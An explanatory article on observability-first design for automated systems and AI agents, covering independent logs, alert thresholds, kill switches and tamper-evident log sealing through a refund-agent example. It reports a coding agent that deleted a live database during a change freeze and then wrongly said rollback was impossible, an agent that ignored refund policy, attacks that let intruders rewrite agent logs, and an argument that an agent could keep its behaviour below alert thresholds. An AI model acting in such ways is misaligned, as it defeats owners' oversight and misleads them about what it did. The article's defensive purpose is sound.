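# Observability-first design for automated systems: independent logs, alert thresholds and kill switches

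## The three parts of the design and how they fit together

In observability-first design, the owner of an automated system gives it power to act only once people can see what it does, know in advance what will count as trouble, and can stop it from the place where they watch. One component meets each condition. An independent log is a record of the system's actions that the system itself cannot write, alter, delete or switch off, and that survives the system's failure. An alert threshold is a value of a measured quantity, set by people before operation begins, at which a stated response must follow. A kill switch stops the system from acting, whether or not the system cooperates. The same design problem arises in online services, trading systems, factory machines and AI agents, which are programs in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out with tools such as a web browser or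 a payment account.

### Automated systems and how much they do alone

An automated system carries out actions without a person performing each one. In a semi-autonomous system, a person still approves or supervises some of those actions. An autonomous system acts on its own, and people at most watch it and stop it. Engineers have graded the levels in between for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote-controlled undersea work, and cites the levels of driving automation used by regulators and carmakers as a later example.

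*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) bases its scale on the user's role, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The distinction between approver and observer matters most here. An agent with an approver plans and works alone, but consults the user when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve or needs approval for a consequential action. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. Because the observer cannot correct the agent's course or answer its questions, any safety that people provide during operation depends on the log and the switch.

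Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as something developers choose separately from the agent's capability. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has more autonomy than a well-equipped agent that keeps asking for feedback. A fairly simple system can therefore need independent logs, alert thresholds and a kill switch.

For example, a shop might let an agent refund customers up to €200 at a time without asking anyone. The agent normally makes one refund a minute, averaging €50. The shop can tolerate a loss of €10,000. Two faults could develop, one fast and one slow.

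| | Refunds | Wrongful payments |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 1 a minute, averaging €50 | none |
| Fast fault | 20 extra a minute | €1,000 a minute |
| Slow fault | 1 extra a minute | €50 a minute |

Each of these refunds, honest or wrongful, is an authorised action because the agent's permissions allow it, even if it is unwise or unintended.

The shop could have an employee approve each refund instead. That would make the system semi-autonomous and might well catch the fast fault, but it would also use up much of the labour the agent was supposed to save. Anthropic (2026), the company that develops the Claude models, makes this point in a filing to the US standards agency NIST, arguing that if a person must approve every action, that person might as well do the task. Approval can also become a habit, and an employee who has approved a thousand honest refunds is unlikely to check the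 next one carefully. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of the approver's role, since people who have lost interest take less care over what they approve.

### Observing, monitoring and controlling

The engineer Rudolf Kálmán introduced the term "observability" in control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems. A system is observable if its outputs are enough to work out its internal state. For instance, an engineer who knows how many cars were in a road tunnel at the start can use counters at its two ends to work out how many are inside later.

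Linear systems have an exact test for observability. Let the vector *x* hold the *n* numbers that describe the state. Let the state change as d*x*/d*t* = *Ax* + *Bu*, where *u* stands for the inputs, and let the instruments read *y* = *Cx*. The system is observable exactly when the matrix made by stacking *C*, *CA*, *CA*² and so on up to *CA*ⁿ⁻¹ has rank *n*. This means that the readings and their successive rates of change give enough independent equations to solve for every part of the state. A system is controllable if some choice of inputs can steer it to any state. The test for this is that the matrix made by placing *B*, *AB* and so on up to *A*ⁿ⁻¹*B* side by side must also have rank *n*.

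The first test does not use the matrix *B*, which describes the levers, and the second does not use *C*, which describes the instruments. People may therefore be able to see everything in a system but steer none of it, or the reverse. For example, a shop might have a perfect live view of its refunds but no way to halt them. Another might be able to halt the agent at will but learn of wrongful refunds only from its bank statement.

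Software engineers adopted the term "observability" without the rank test, because nobody can write down a short list of numbers that captures the state of a large online service. O'Reilly's *What Is Observability?* says they borrowed the term because systems had grown far more complex while debugging practice had stayed much the same, and the older tools could not find deeply hidden problems quickly. In *I'm Charity Majors, Ask Me Anything!*, the software engineer Charity Majors says the biggest misconception about observability is that it is a synonym for monitoring. In her account, monitoring deals with "known-unknowns", problems people already know about and can watch for, much as a developer who knows about a bug can write a test for it. Observability is a property of the system and mainly concerns unknown-unknowns, the problems nobody had thought of. It depends on whether people can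 query the system's records in new ways when something odd turns up.

The shop needs both. A rule that raises an alert when refunds per minute exceed a set value is monitoring, and it catches the fast fault because someone foresaw that refunds might multiply. If the agent instead starts refunding orders that never shipped, at the usual rate and for the usual amounts, no rule on the rate will catch it. An employee who suspects the problem could still find it if the log links every refund to its order. If the shop had kept only the total paid out each hour, the employee could not check this, or even tell many small refunds from a few large ones.

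An action log records what the agent did, but seldom why. If the agent is built on a large AI model, even its makers may not know why it acted as it did. The design works without that explanation, because an employee can see that refunds have gone wrong and stop them before anyone understands the cause.

The difference between observing and controlling also applies to the tools people use. An observation interface is the screen or program people use to watch the system, and it gives them no rights to operate or reconfigure it. A control interface consists of the tools and credentials for operating, configuring or deploying the system. At the shop, someone with access to it could raise the €200 limit. Few people should have a control interface, though many can safely have an observation interface. A stop button is hard to assign to either group because it is a form of control, but the people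 watching the system are the most likely to need it.

### Why permitted actions need recording

Security logs have traditionally recorded mainly refusals, such as a wrong password, a blocked connection or an attempt to open a forbidden file. For the refund agent, such a log would be empty. During the fast fault, each refund would be under €200, so the permission check would allow it.

A check that approves or rejects one action at a time can work correctly and still allow harm that comes from a series of actions or the circumstances around them. A cap on each refund doesn't limit the total if the number of refunds is unlimited. The sequence of actions can matter too. An agent might pay a refund and then reopen the order, which makes it eligible for another refund. Sometimes the harm depends on information outside the check, such as whether the goods ever left the warehouse.

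Anthropic's filing gives three examples of agents that do harm within their permissions without being hacked or misused. A user asks an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person, meaning only the emails that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes every email that fits either. An agent without access to email finds that it can pass on a message by editing a calendar invitation's description. An agent barred from the personnel system uses budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage, all of which it is allowed to read, to work out what employees earn.

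Official definitions do not clearly cover such cases. NIST's guidance on incident response, which rests on a 2014 federal statute, defines an incident as an occurrence "without lawful authority" that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems. Anthropic points out that an agent using access the user gave it arguably has lawful authority, and that all seven of the guidance's sample incidents begin with "an attacker". Anthropic has some interest in how regulators classify its products' failures, but Microsoft raised the same complaint, according to *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a review of more than 80 filings in the same consultation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* describes the task after deployment as detecting when an agent departs from its authorised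 purpose and intervening, even if the agent has valid credentials and legitimate permissions.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, argues that an agent with aims of its own could gather data, credentials and influence through steps that are each permitted. The institute also argues that a capable agent could in principle work out how an organisation monitors it and keep its behaviour below the alert thresholds.

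These are mostly thought experiments, but there are also some thin reports from business. Digital Today, a Korean news outlet, relays an account from Suja Viswesan, an IBM vice president, of a customer-service agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own. The same article describes a drinks maker whose AI system did not recognise new holiday labels and kept instructing the factory to produce more, which left the company with hundreds of thousands of surplus units. The drinks case is close to the refund agent's fast fault because the damage came from repeating an instruction that would have been unremarkable once.

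The shop should probably add a permission rule that limits how much the agent may pay out per hour. Such a rule has to keep a running total of permitted refunds, so it already depends on a record of them, and the hourly limit is an alert threshold with an automatic response attached. The rule also addresses only the quantity of refunds. To write rules for every harmful order of events and every relevant circumstance, the shop would have to foresee them all.

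The log need not include every permitted action. Microsoft's *Things to Watch for when Building Observable Systems* warns engineers against measuring whatever they can, because data that nobody acts on becomes noise, but acknowledges that forecasting every possible failure is sometimes very difficult. One way to reconcile these points is to log every action that has an effect outside the system and raise alerts on only a few quantities. Microsoft also asks for rich context in each entry, without customers' personal information. A refund entry could include the time, the amount, the order number and the agent's stated reason, but omit the customer's name.

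### How the parts depend on one another

The switch depends on the threshold, which depends on the log. If the shop relies on the agent's own report of its refunds, the fault that produces extra refunds may also leave them out of the report. The count then stays at one a minute, so even a well-chosen threshold doesn't trigger an alert while the shop loses money.

If the shop has a sound log but no threshold, the log records every wrongful refund, but nobody has a reason to open it overnight. Even an employee who happens to look must decide on the spot whether a busy minute is a fault or the end of a sale, and whether to wake the manager. Setting a threshold settles both questions in advance. Choosing its value is harder, because a low threshold causes false alarms and a high one lets a slow fault continue without an alert.

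If a system has a log and an alert threshold but no kill switch, the right person is alerted in time but cannot stop the agent. For example, only the software supplier may be able to halt it, and the supplier's office may be closed when the alert arrives.

A kill switch would still work without the other two parts, since an employee could press it after enough customers had mentioned their surprise refunds. But that employee would have no reason to press it sooner, which is why Feng and colleagues call effective monitoring tools critical to an off-switch for fully autonomous agents. The log depends least on the other parts, because investigators can use it after the event even if every alert failed, but on its own it only documents the loss.

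Recording, detecting, deciding and stopping must together fit within a time budget, which is the time before the harm exceeds what the owner can tolerate. For the shop, the limit on harm is €10,000, and the fast fault reaches it far sooner than the slow one.

### What "first" means

"First" means that the shop builds the log, sets the thresholds and tests the switch before it gives the agent the credential that moves money. Until then, the agent can propose refunds for employees to pay. During this trial period the shop learns that one refund a minute, averaging €50, is normal, and without such a record it could only guess at the thresholds.

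Microsoft's engineers list "observability as an afterthought" as a pitfall because teams that leave logging until the end lose insight during development. That reason concerns convenience, but there is a more important one for systems that can spend money or move machinery. The owner knows least about such a system's faults in its first days of operation, and a team that adds the log later has no record of those days.

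Some faults will appear only in live use, so operators should grant power in steps. Anthropic describes releasing its browsing agent, Claude in Chrome, to roughly a thousand subscribers first and using what it learned to build safeguards before opening it to all paying users. In an observability-first design, each such step counts as a new grant of power, so the log, the thresholds and the switch must cover the larger scope first. Similarly, Feng and colleagues propose agent certificates that a new tool or environment can invalidate, in which case the developer must apply again. By the same logic, the shop would have to check all three parts again if it raised the limit per refund or let the agent change customers' bank details.

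How much of this design a system needs depends on what it can reach. Anthropic contrasts a coding assistant confined to a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains mistakes, with an agent that can write to live production systems, which needs much more. Builders have few settled standards to follow. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, NIST's digest of the consultation, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting. Wallsten and Oh Lam found that several respondents consider logging and observability standards underdeveloped.

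## Why the log must be independent of the system it records

If the refund agent keeps its own log, the log can fail in three largely unrelated ways. Whatever breaks the agent may also break the log. The agent may record something other than what happened. An intruder, or the agent itself, may change the entries afterwards. The log should be independent for these reasons, even though the agent already handles the time, amount and order number of every refund and could easily write them to a file.

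### Shared failure

On 12 June 2025 Google Cloud, which rents computing to other companies, failed across the world for several hours. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a customer's copy of Google's incident report, traces the outage to Service Control, the program that checks whether each incoming request is authorised and within its quota. Google had added new code to it two weeks earlier, but nothing triggered the faulty part until about 17:45 UTC, when a policy change with blank fields spread to every region within seconds. The code could not handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed, restarted and crashed again.

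Google's engineers were working on the outage within two minutes, but customers heard nothing official for about an hour because it had also taken down the infrastructure behind the public status page. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud too, which Google concedes left them "without a signal of the incident".

GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, reported in its *Incident Review* (2025) that its alerts fired at 18:06, 16 minutes after the damage began, and that the engineer on call received more than 17 of them within minutes. But the engineers then found gaps in their measurements, because GitLab stored them on Google Cloud. They could not open a support case through Google's console, which was down, or look up the escalation procedure in their own handbook. Google's status page stayed green until 18:49, which was arguably worse than a blank page because it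 gave customers reason to look for the fault in their own systems.

If a system and its monitor stop together, the harm may be limited, because the stopped system takes no further actions. But in the June outage, the technology outlet BTW Media reports, Google said the main fault did not directly affect computing resources that were already running, while monitoring products and the console had errors. A refund agent on one of those machines might have kept paying customers while the shop's screens were blank.

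Airbnb found a similar weakness in its monitoring. Allawala's *Monitoring reliably at scale* describes a "circular dependency" in which the company's measurements travelled through the same systems they were supposed to describe. Staying on shared groups of machines was cheap but kept the dependency. Running separate groups would have required specialist maintenance that the small monitoring team did not want to take on. The team settled on dedicated machines that Airbnb's cloud team still maintains. The two teams make only one major change at a time and try it on less important machines first. The monitoring team also built a separate network path so that a fault in the main network could not delay the data about that fault.

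Airbnb then needed a way to detect failures in the monitoring itself. A second set of monitoring servers watches the first, but a third set to watch the second would need a fourth. Airbnb avoided this with a dead man's switch, which raises an alarm when a steady signal stops. The second set of servers sends constant messages to a service run by Amazon, and an alarm there calls an engineer if the messages stop. Allawala reports no outage that the new design has caught, so the article is stronger evidence that the problem exists than that the design solves it.

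### Mistaken self-report

A log can be wrong even if it survives every outage and nobody tampers with it. Suppose the refund agent writes "refunded €50" when it sends a request to the payment company. The company pays, but its confirmation gets lost, so the agent sends the request again and the company pays again. The customer receives €100, while the agent's log shows one refund that took two attempts. The agent logged what it intended to do, and only the payment company's record shows both payments.

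AI agents make this worse because they also answer questions about their actions, and their fluent answers are sometimes wrong. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of an app that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building with it, during a freeze on all changes (Fortune, 2025). SaaStr, the business community Lemkin founded, puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which restores an earlier state, was impossible. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the rollback did work.

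SaaStr calls this deception, though it puts "lied" in quotation marks. The article also offers a more mundane explanation, that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollback. Without that information, an agent could easily give a confident wrong answer. The cause made little difference to Lemkin at the time, because an owner who believes the data is gone may not try to recover it.

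Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion, but the account of the agent's later statements comes mainly from Lemkin. The explanation that the agent "panicked" when its database queries came back empty deserves even less trust, because it comes from the agent, which was wrong about the rollback. Replit has since separated development databases from live ones and given the agent access to the documentation. This access should make the agent's answers more accurate, but a user who relies on them is still taking the agent's word. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement.

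### Alteration

Even an accurate log entry is useful only if it stays unchanged. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that most of the agents they studied keep a simple log file that malicious tools or add-ons can overwrite. These agents were of the same type as OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on a user's own computer and can reach files, email and online accounts. The finding therefore does not extend to hosted coding assistants, whose makers control the environment more tightly.

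The researchers attacked four of these agents, mostly in their recommended default settings. In the log test, the attacker could only send messages to the agent, and tried to gain the ability to change old entries as well as add new ones. This worked within three attempts on OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw, but failed on Nanobot. IronClaw's developers had prioritized security, and NemoClaw runs the whole agent in a sandbox, but a sandbox doesn't protect a log stored inside it with the agent.

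To decide whether an attack had worked, Pirch and colleagues needed a log that did not depend on the agents' replies, so they attached probes to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs must go through the kernel to open a file or use the network. The researchers wanted to catch each effect at once, because an agent's later actions might undo it.

A system can alter its own log. An agent told to free up disk space might delete its log as clutter, and the OpenAI agent incident of 2026 involved altered transcripts.

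### From the reference monitor to AU-9

The worry about alteration is much older than AI agents. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, examined computers that people with different security clearances had to share. A hostile user could modify the operating system to bypass or suspend its security controls. Anderson's panel blamed designers who had assumed a friendly environment and built controls only against accidents. It saw little chance of making a system secure by adding protections later.

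The panel proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data or devices. Every attempt must go through it, nobody must be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify. Every known "tiger team", a group that tests a computer's security by attacking it, had succeeded. But a team's failure would not have proved the system secure, because the team might have missed flaws. People therefore have to be able to examine the mechanism itself.

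The same conditions apply to a gateway, a component outside the agent that its actions must pass through to take effect. If some refunds can go around the gateway, its log will have gaps. If the agent can edit the gateway, the log is no better than a self-report. And if the gateway is a very large program, nobody can be confident that it avoids either problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues for a check each time an agent calls a tool, instead of one broad permission at the start. It also argues that people should be able to trace each consequential action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. Few of the deployments it reviewed reliably allow all of this.

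The usual reference for logs is control AU-9 in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. It requires organisations to protect audit records and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion. Open Security Architecture notes that the current revision adds a requirement to alert named people when someone breaks that protection. Optional extras include write-once storage media and, in SPARTA's *AU-9(7)*, keeping the log on a different operating system from the one it covers.

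For systems where a breach would do the most harm, NIST also expects organisations to keep the records on a physically different system. STIGViewer's *Store on Separate Physical Systems or Components* reproduces the reason, which is that an intruder who compromises the system should not also get the records. This reason concerns alteration. Separate storage also helps against shared failure, but it does nothing about mistaken self-report, because it preserves wrong entries as well as right ones.

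The control also doesn't require a live copy. Organisations choose how often to transfer their records, but the strictest level of FedRAMP, the US government's approval scheme for cloud services, requires a transfer at least once a week, according to Cloudaware's *AU-9(2) Store on Separate Physical Systems or Components (H)*. A company could comply and still leave an intruder several days to edit the original records before the next transfer.

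### Degrees of independence

A log can be separate from the agent in some ways but not others, so the table lists each kind of separation individually.

| The log has its own | Shared failure | Mistaken self-report | Alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Survives a crash of the agent's program | Helps only if this process carries out or relays the actions | Little help if the agent's tools can reach the same files |
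| Machine | Survives a crash or power cut on the agent's machine | No help | Stops tools that can reach only local files |
| Credentials | No help | No help | Stops the agent, or an intruder using its credentials, from rewriting entries |
| Network | Survives failure or congestion of the main network | No help | A one-way link blocks interactive access to the log |
| Cloud provider | Survives a provider-wide outage, unless there is a hidden dependency | No help | Stops an intruder who controls the account with the agent's provider |
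| Organisation | Survives trouble that affects the owner's whole company | Helps if the other organisation took part in the action | Stops the owner's staff from changing entries |

Moving a log further from the agent does little to prevent mistaken self-reports, because the agent still writes the entries. The remedy is to have a different observer write them, such as the gateway that passes on a refund or the payment company that pays it. Separate credentials are probably the cheapest way to protect the log from being altered. A more specialised protection is a one-way link, which NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* describes as hardware that lets data flow in only one direction, also called a data diode.

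Using a second cloud provider may give less protection than its price suggests. Grafana (2025), which sells monitoring as a service, reported trouble during Google's June outage even for customers whose monitoring ran on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud. One cause was that Fastly, which delivers the files for Grafana's web pages, was also affected by the outage. People who had already logged in and had the files stored on their computers noticed nothing. A shop that had put its monitor with another provider could still have been unable to see what its agent was doing.

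### Whether full independence is possible

No recorder is fully independent, because it has to get its data from somewhere. An outage in London in October 2026 shows how much a common source can matter. Google Cloud had two controllers at a data centre there, either of which could start the emergency generators if the mains failed. One of the two supply lines was disconnected for repairs when a cable fault cut the other. The sensors were on the utility's side of the open switch, so they measured live voltage on a line that was no longer feeding the building. Both controllers ran the same logic on the same readings, and neither started the generators. When staff tried to switch the supply remotely, the system blocked them because of the same reading, and the batteries ran out.

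The spare controller would have helped if the other had broken down, but it couldn't help when both used the same misleading measurement. Similarly, two logs that copy one agent's account of its refunds will both be wrong if that account is wrong.

Separation also costs money. Airbnb's monitoring data exceeds its business traffic by orders of magnitude, so building a separate path for it takes a lot of engineering. Every added part can also fail. Google's Service Control checks each request before it goes through, much as a reference monitor must, and when it crashed, it stopped requests around the world. Google now plans to make it "fail open", so that requests go through when the check is broken. In a refund gateway, failing open would let the agent pay customers with no record. The shop should probably make refunds wait instead, since a late refund does little harm, but a hospital might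 have to decide differently.

These objections show that no log can be perfectly independent, but the shop doesn't need one that is. It can choose each form of separation to protect against a particular failure. It can check the agent's reports for mistakes against the payment company's record, which exists anyway. It can give the log its own credentials, so that the agent can add entries but never change them. It can guard against a shared outage with a dead man's switch at another provider, which costs far less than a second copy of everything but shows only that the monitoring has stopped sending signals.

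The shop can then compare the two records. The payment company's record may arrive late and won't include the agent's reason for a refund, while the agent's log has the reason but may be wrong about the payment. An employee can investigate any mismatch. The comparison only catches errors that the two records don't share. If the agent supplies the order number for both, for instance, a wrong number will appear in both and the records will still match.

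## How an independent log is captured, sealed and checked

Suppose a customer returns a faulty kettle and the refund agent decides to pay back €60. The gateway checks the agent's request and passes it to the payment company, which moves the money. The shop could record the refund at the agent, the gateway or the payment company, and each record would leave out something that another contains.

### Where to capture an action

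| Capture point | What the record contains | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent | The request, the messages the agent read, and refunds it considered but dropped | Anything the agent fails to write, and whether the money moved |
| At the gateway | Every request that passes through, and the result of the permission check | Requests that go around the gateway, and payments whose confirmation got lost |
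| At the payment company | Every payment from the shop's account, by whatever route | Refused requests, the order's history and the reason for the refund |

The gateway is usually the best place for the main record because it handles the refund before the money moves and can still refuse it. But if the agent also has a password for the payment company's website, it can refund a customer without leaving an entry at the gateway, and only the payment company's list would show that refund.

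*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common log format for AI agents. An agent may write its own log at the two lowest of five trust levels, which grade how firmly others have verified the agent's identity. At higher levels, a separate component such as a gateway should write the entries and sign them with its own key. Sharif reasons that this component has no incentive to omit or alter anything. But the company that runs it might have an incentive if a customer sues over a refund and the log supports the customer.

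The format also covers when the recorder writes each entry, because an entry written only after a payment can't prove that anything checked the payment first. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, Sharif requires two linked entries for any action that moves money, one recording the decision to allow it and one recording the result. In Sharif's worked example, a gateway logs its approval of a £500 transfer 0.31 seconds into the session, and the transfer then takes 0.89 seconds. If the payment company's confirmation never arrives, the log shows an approval with no matching result, and an employee knows which payment to ask about.

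### What an entry contains

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, describe a prototype that records each action in eight fields. For the kettle, they might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Refund €60 on order 5512 |
| Permission check | Allowed under the refund rules, version 14 |
| Human approval | None, because the amount is under €200 |
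| Command executed | The exact request sent to the payment company |
| Effect | The payment company's confirmation number |
| Sources used | The customer's message and the order record |
| Software version | Agent 2.3, with the versions of its tools |
| Delegated by | The customer-service agent, on the support manager's authority |

The log records the proposed action and the executed command in separate fields because a fault between them could turn a €60 refund into a €600 one. The rule version lets an employee investigating in June judge a January refund by the rules in force in January. If a customer hides an instruction to the agent in a message, an employee can use the recorded sources to look for every refund that drew on that message. For approvals, Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a cryptographic signature that ties the approver to the specific action. A typed name would be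 weak evidence of approval, since anyone who could write to the log could add one.

The delegation field fills a gap in the payment company's record, which shows only that the shop's account made the payment. Surapani and colleagues distinguish the person who starts a task, the company that runs the agent, the main agent, any helper agents and the tool that carries out the action. A helper agent may hold a valid credential for an action that the person who started the task never delegated, and this is visible in the log only if the log includes the whole chain from person to tool.

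Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's written reasoning because it varies between models and versions, may contain private or proprietary material, and some model providers may forbid customers to log it. Sharif's format allows a fingerprint of the reasoning, which can later confirm that a separately stored copy is genuine but can't replace a lost one. The shop could still have the agent give a short reason with each proposed refund, if employees treat it as the agent's own statement.

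Separate fields also make a log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in artificial logs and looked for the permission check on a destructive command. A text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of the permission field returned only the right entry. The researchers wrote the queries themselves and compared their log with a very basic one, so a company with a mature logging product should expect a smaller gain.

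### The hash chain

Sealing a log lets people detect later changes to it but can't prevent them. Sealing relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and even a small change almost always gives a different one. In a hash chain, each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it.

For example, a toy rule could compute an entry's fingerprint by multiplying the refund in euros by 7, adding three times the previous entry's fingerprint, and keeping the last two digits.

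| Entry | Refund | Previous fingerprint, stored in the entry | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €40 | 0 | 7 × 40 + 3 × 0 = 280 | 80 |
| 2 | €190 | 80 | 7 × 190 + 3 × 80 = 1,570 | 70 |
| 3 | €25 | 70 | 7 × 25 + 3 × 70 = 385 | 85 |

Suppose an intruder hides a wrongful payment by changing entry 2 from €190 to €19. An employee who recalculates that entry's fingerprint gets 7 × 19 + 3 × 80 = 373, which gives a fingerprint of 73. Entry 3 still contains the original fingerprint, 70, so the employee knows that something has changed.

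The intruder could also replace the 70 in entry 3 with 73. The fingerprint of entry 3 would then change from 85 to 94, and in a longer log the intruder would have to recalculate every later fingerprint too, which a computer can do in moments. The chain therefore reveals the change only if someone beyond the intruder's reach has a copy of the original fingerprint of entry 3 or a later entry. If the shop's accountant had noted down the 85, the altered log would not match it.

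The toy rule is too weak for real use. Changing €190 to €90 gives 870, which also ends in 70, so nobody would notice. Sharif uses SHA-256, as do Bindschaedler and colleagues. It is a standard hash function whose fingerprints are 64 characters long when written out. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

The recorder must also write every entry in one fixed form before it calculates the fingerprint, because "€60" and "€60.00" would produce different fingerprints. Sharif uses a standardised form of JSON, a common text format for data. Bindschaedler and colleagues chose a binary format because they consider JSON's handling of decimals and field order too error-prone.

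### Merkle trees and forward security

A hash chain is a clumsy way to prove a single entry to an outsider. If a customer disputes the kettle refund, the shop has to produce that entry and every later one so that the customer can recalculate the chain up to a trusted fingerprint.

A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. With eight refunds, the recorder calculates a fingerprint for each, then joins the fingerprints in pairs and calculates a new fingerprint for each pair. It repeats this with the four results and then with the remaining two, leaving one fingerprint, the root, that depends on all eight refunds. To prove that refund 3 belongs to the tree, the shop supplies that refund, the fingerprint of refund 4, the joint fingerprint of refunds 1 and 2, and the joint fingerprint of refunds 5 to 8. The customer can calculate the root from these and compare it with a trusted copy. Doubling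 the log adds only one fingerprint to the proof, so the proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20.

In 2009 the computer scientists Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach adapted these trees to logs that keep growing. Their design lets the log's keeper prove, with a similarly short list, that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged.

Bindschaedler and colleagues combine trees with a chain. Their recorder builds a tree for each batch of entries and links its root to the previous batch:

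*R*ₜ = *H*(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁)

Here *M*ₜ is the root of batch *t*, *H* is the hash function, and ‖ joins two values end to end. If someone deletes a whole batch, the link in the next batch no longer matches anything.

A different technique protects old entries even if an intruder steals the recorder's secret key. The cryptographers Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described it in 1999, and researchers now call the property forward security or forward integrity. The recorder seals entry 1 with a secret key, runs the key through a hash function to get the key for entry 2, and then erases the old key. An intruder who arrives after entry 500 finds only the key for entry 501. Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so the intruder can't forge seals for earlier entries. A trusted party with a copy of the starting key can recalculate all the later keys and check every seal. The method fails if old keys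 survive, for example in a nightly backup.

### Publishing fingerprints outside the company

If the shop gives an outside party a fingerprint of its log at regular intervals, nobody at the shop can secretly rewrite the entries that fingerprint covers. This also guards against a forked log, in which someone keeps two versions and shows one to the auditor and the other to the payment company. Each version has an unbroken chain, so the two readers need a shared fingerprint to detect the fork.

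The outside party could be a timestamping service, a public log that anyone can inspect, or a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a blockchain because people in a dispute can check it even if they never agreed beforehand on whom to trust. They concede that a company's internal audits need only a hash chain and write-once storage, and that a timestamping service or a public log may be cheaper and simpler when both sides have already agreed on one. One of these simpler options would probably suit the refund shop, since its existing contract with the payment company could name a timestamping service.

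The cost of using a blockchain depends mainly on which one the company chooses. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing fingerprints for 100,000 events, in batches of 100, would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum network but $2.30 on a network that settles through Ethereum. These figures combine measured computing effort with assumed prices.

An intruder can still rewrite entries that no published fingerprint covers yet. Bindschaedler and colleagues assume one event per second, so a batch of 100 fills in 100 seconds. At the shop's normal rate of one refund a minute, it would take 100 minutes. A system this slow should publish a fingerprint at fixed intervals, perhaps every five minutes, even if the batch isn't full.

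Publishing fingerprints, even frequently, protects only the entries they already cover. Suppose the shop publishes a fingerprint at 14:55 and an intruder takes over the gateway at 15:00. Any change to entries made before 14:55 would break the match with the published value. But the intruder can rewrite entries from the last five minutes and add false ones after 15:00 with valid seals. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept the same limit, which they take from Schneier and Kelsey. The seal also does not detect honest mistakes, since an entry with a wrong amount gets a valid fingerprint too.

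### How the Agent Flight Recorder performed

The prototype is about 1,500 lines of Python. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested it mostly on artificial workloads of up to 10,000 events, with eight kinds of action such as database queries, delegation to another agent and requests for approval. They added the prototype's protective layers one at a time to measure how much overhead each added and what it caught.

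With every layer on, recording an event took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. A plain log took about 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the extra layers added about 28 microseconds and 240 bytes. One event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because the recorder had to close a batch and sign it. Even that would hardly delay a refund, and a production version could do the signing in the background. A replay of five real sessions of SWE-agent, a program that fixes software bugs, showed the same pattern. The replay covered only 38 events and tested speed and storage, not tampering.

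For the tampering tests, the researchers edited, deleted or reordered entries at ten places in a log of 10,000, and also created forks.

| Layers in use | Edits and deletions caught | Reorderings caught | Forks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hash chain | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Chain and Merkle trees | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Chain, trees and published fingerprints | 100% | 100% | 100% |

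The chain missed changes to the last entry, because no later entry held its fingerprint. The trees caught these changes, and the published fingerprints exposed the forks. No untouched log raised a false alarm.

These results are what the mathematics predicts, so they mainly confirm that the program works as designed. They provide less evidence about how the log would hold up against a determined intruder. Someone who controlled the recorder could recalculate the chain and the trees together, and only the published fingerprints would then reveal the change. The researchers also didn't compare the blockchain with a timestamping service or another alternative, so it's unclear whether a company would gain anything in practice from using it.

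Most importantly, Bindschaedler and colleagues state that the system does not aim to guarantee a complete log. It protects the entries it receives but can't detect whether any actions are missing. If an agent bypassed the gateway to pay customers, the log would still pass every test in the table.

### Finding missing entries

Sequence numbers are the simplest check for gaps. If the gateway numbers its entries, a jump from 4,126 to 4,128 shows that one is missing. The numbers alone don't reveal that the newest entries are missing or that the logger has stopped, because a log that ends at 4,126 looks the same when there was nothing more to record. A heartbeat covers both cases. It works like Airbnb's dead man's switch, except that each message also includes the logger's latest sequence number, so a log that ends before the last reported number has lost entries.

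Sharif includes similar checks. A session should close with an entry giving the total number of records, and after a crash the agent must add an entry that documents the gap. In high-risk systems, a break in the chain must trigger an alert to the operator within an hour. That is too slow for the refund shop, which would lose €60,000 to the fast fault in that time.

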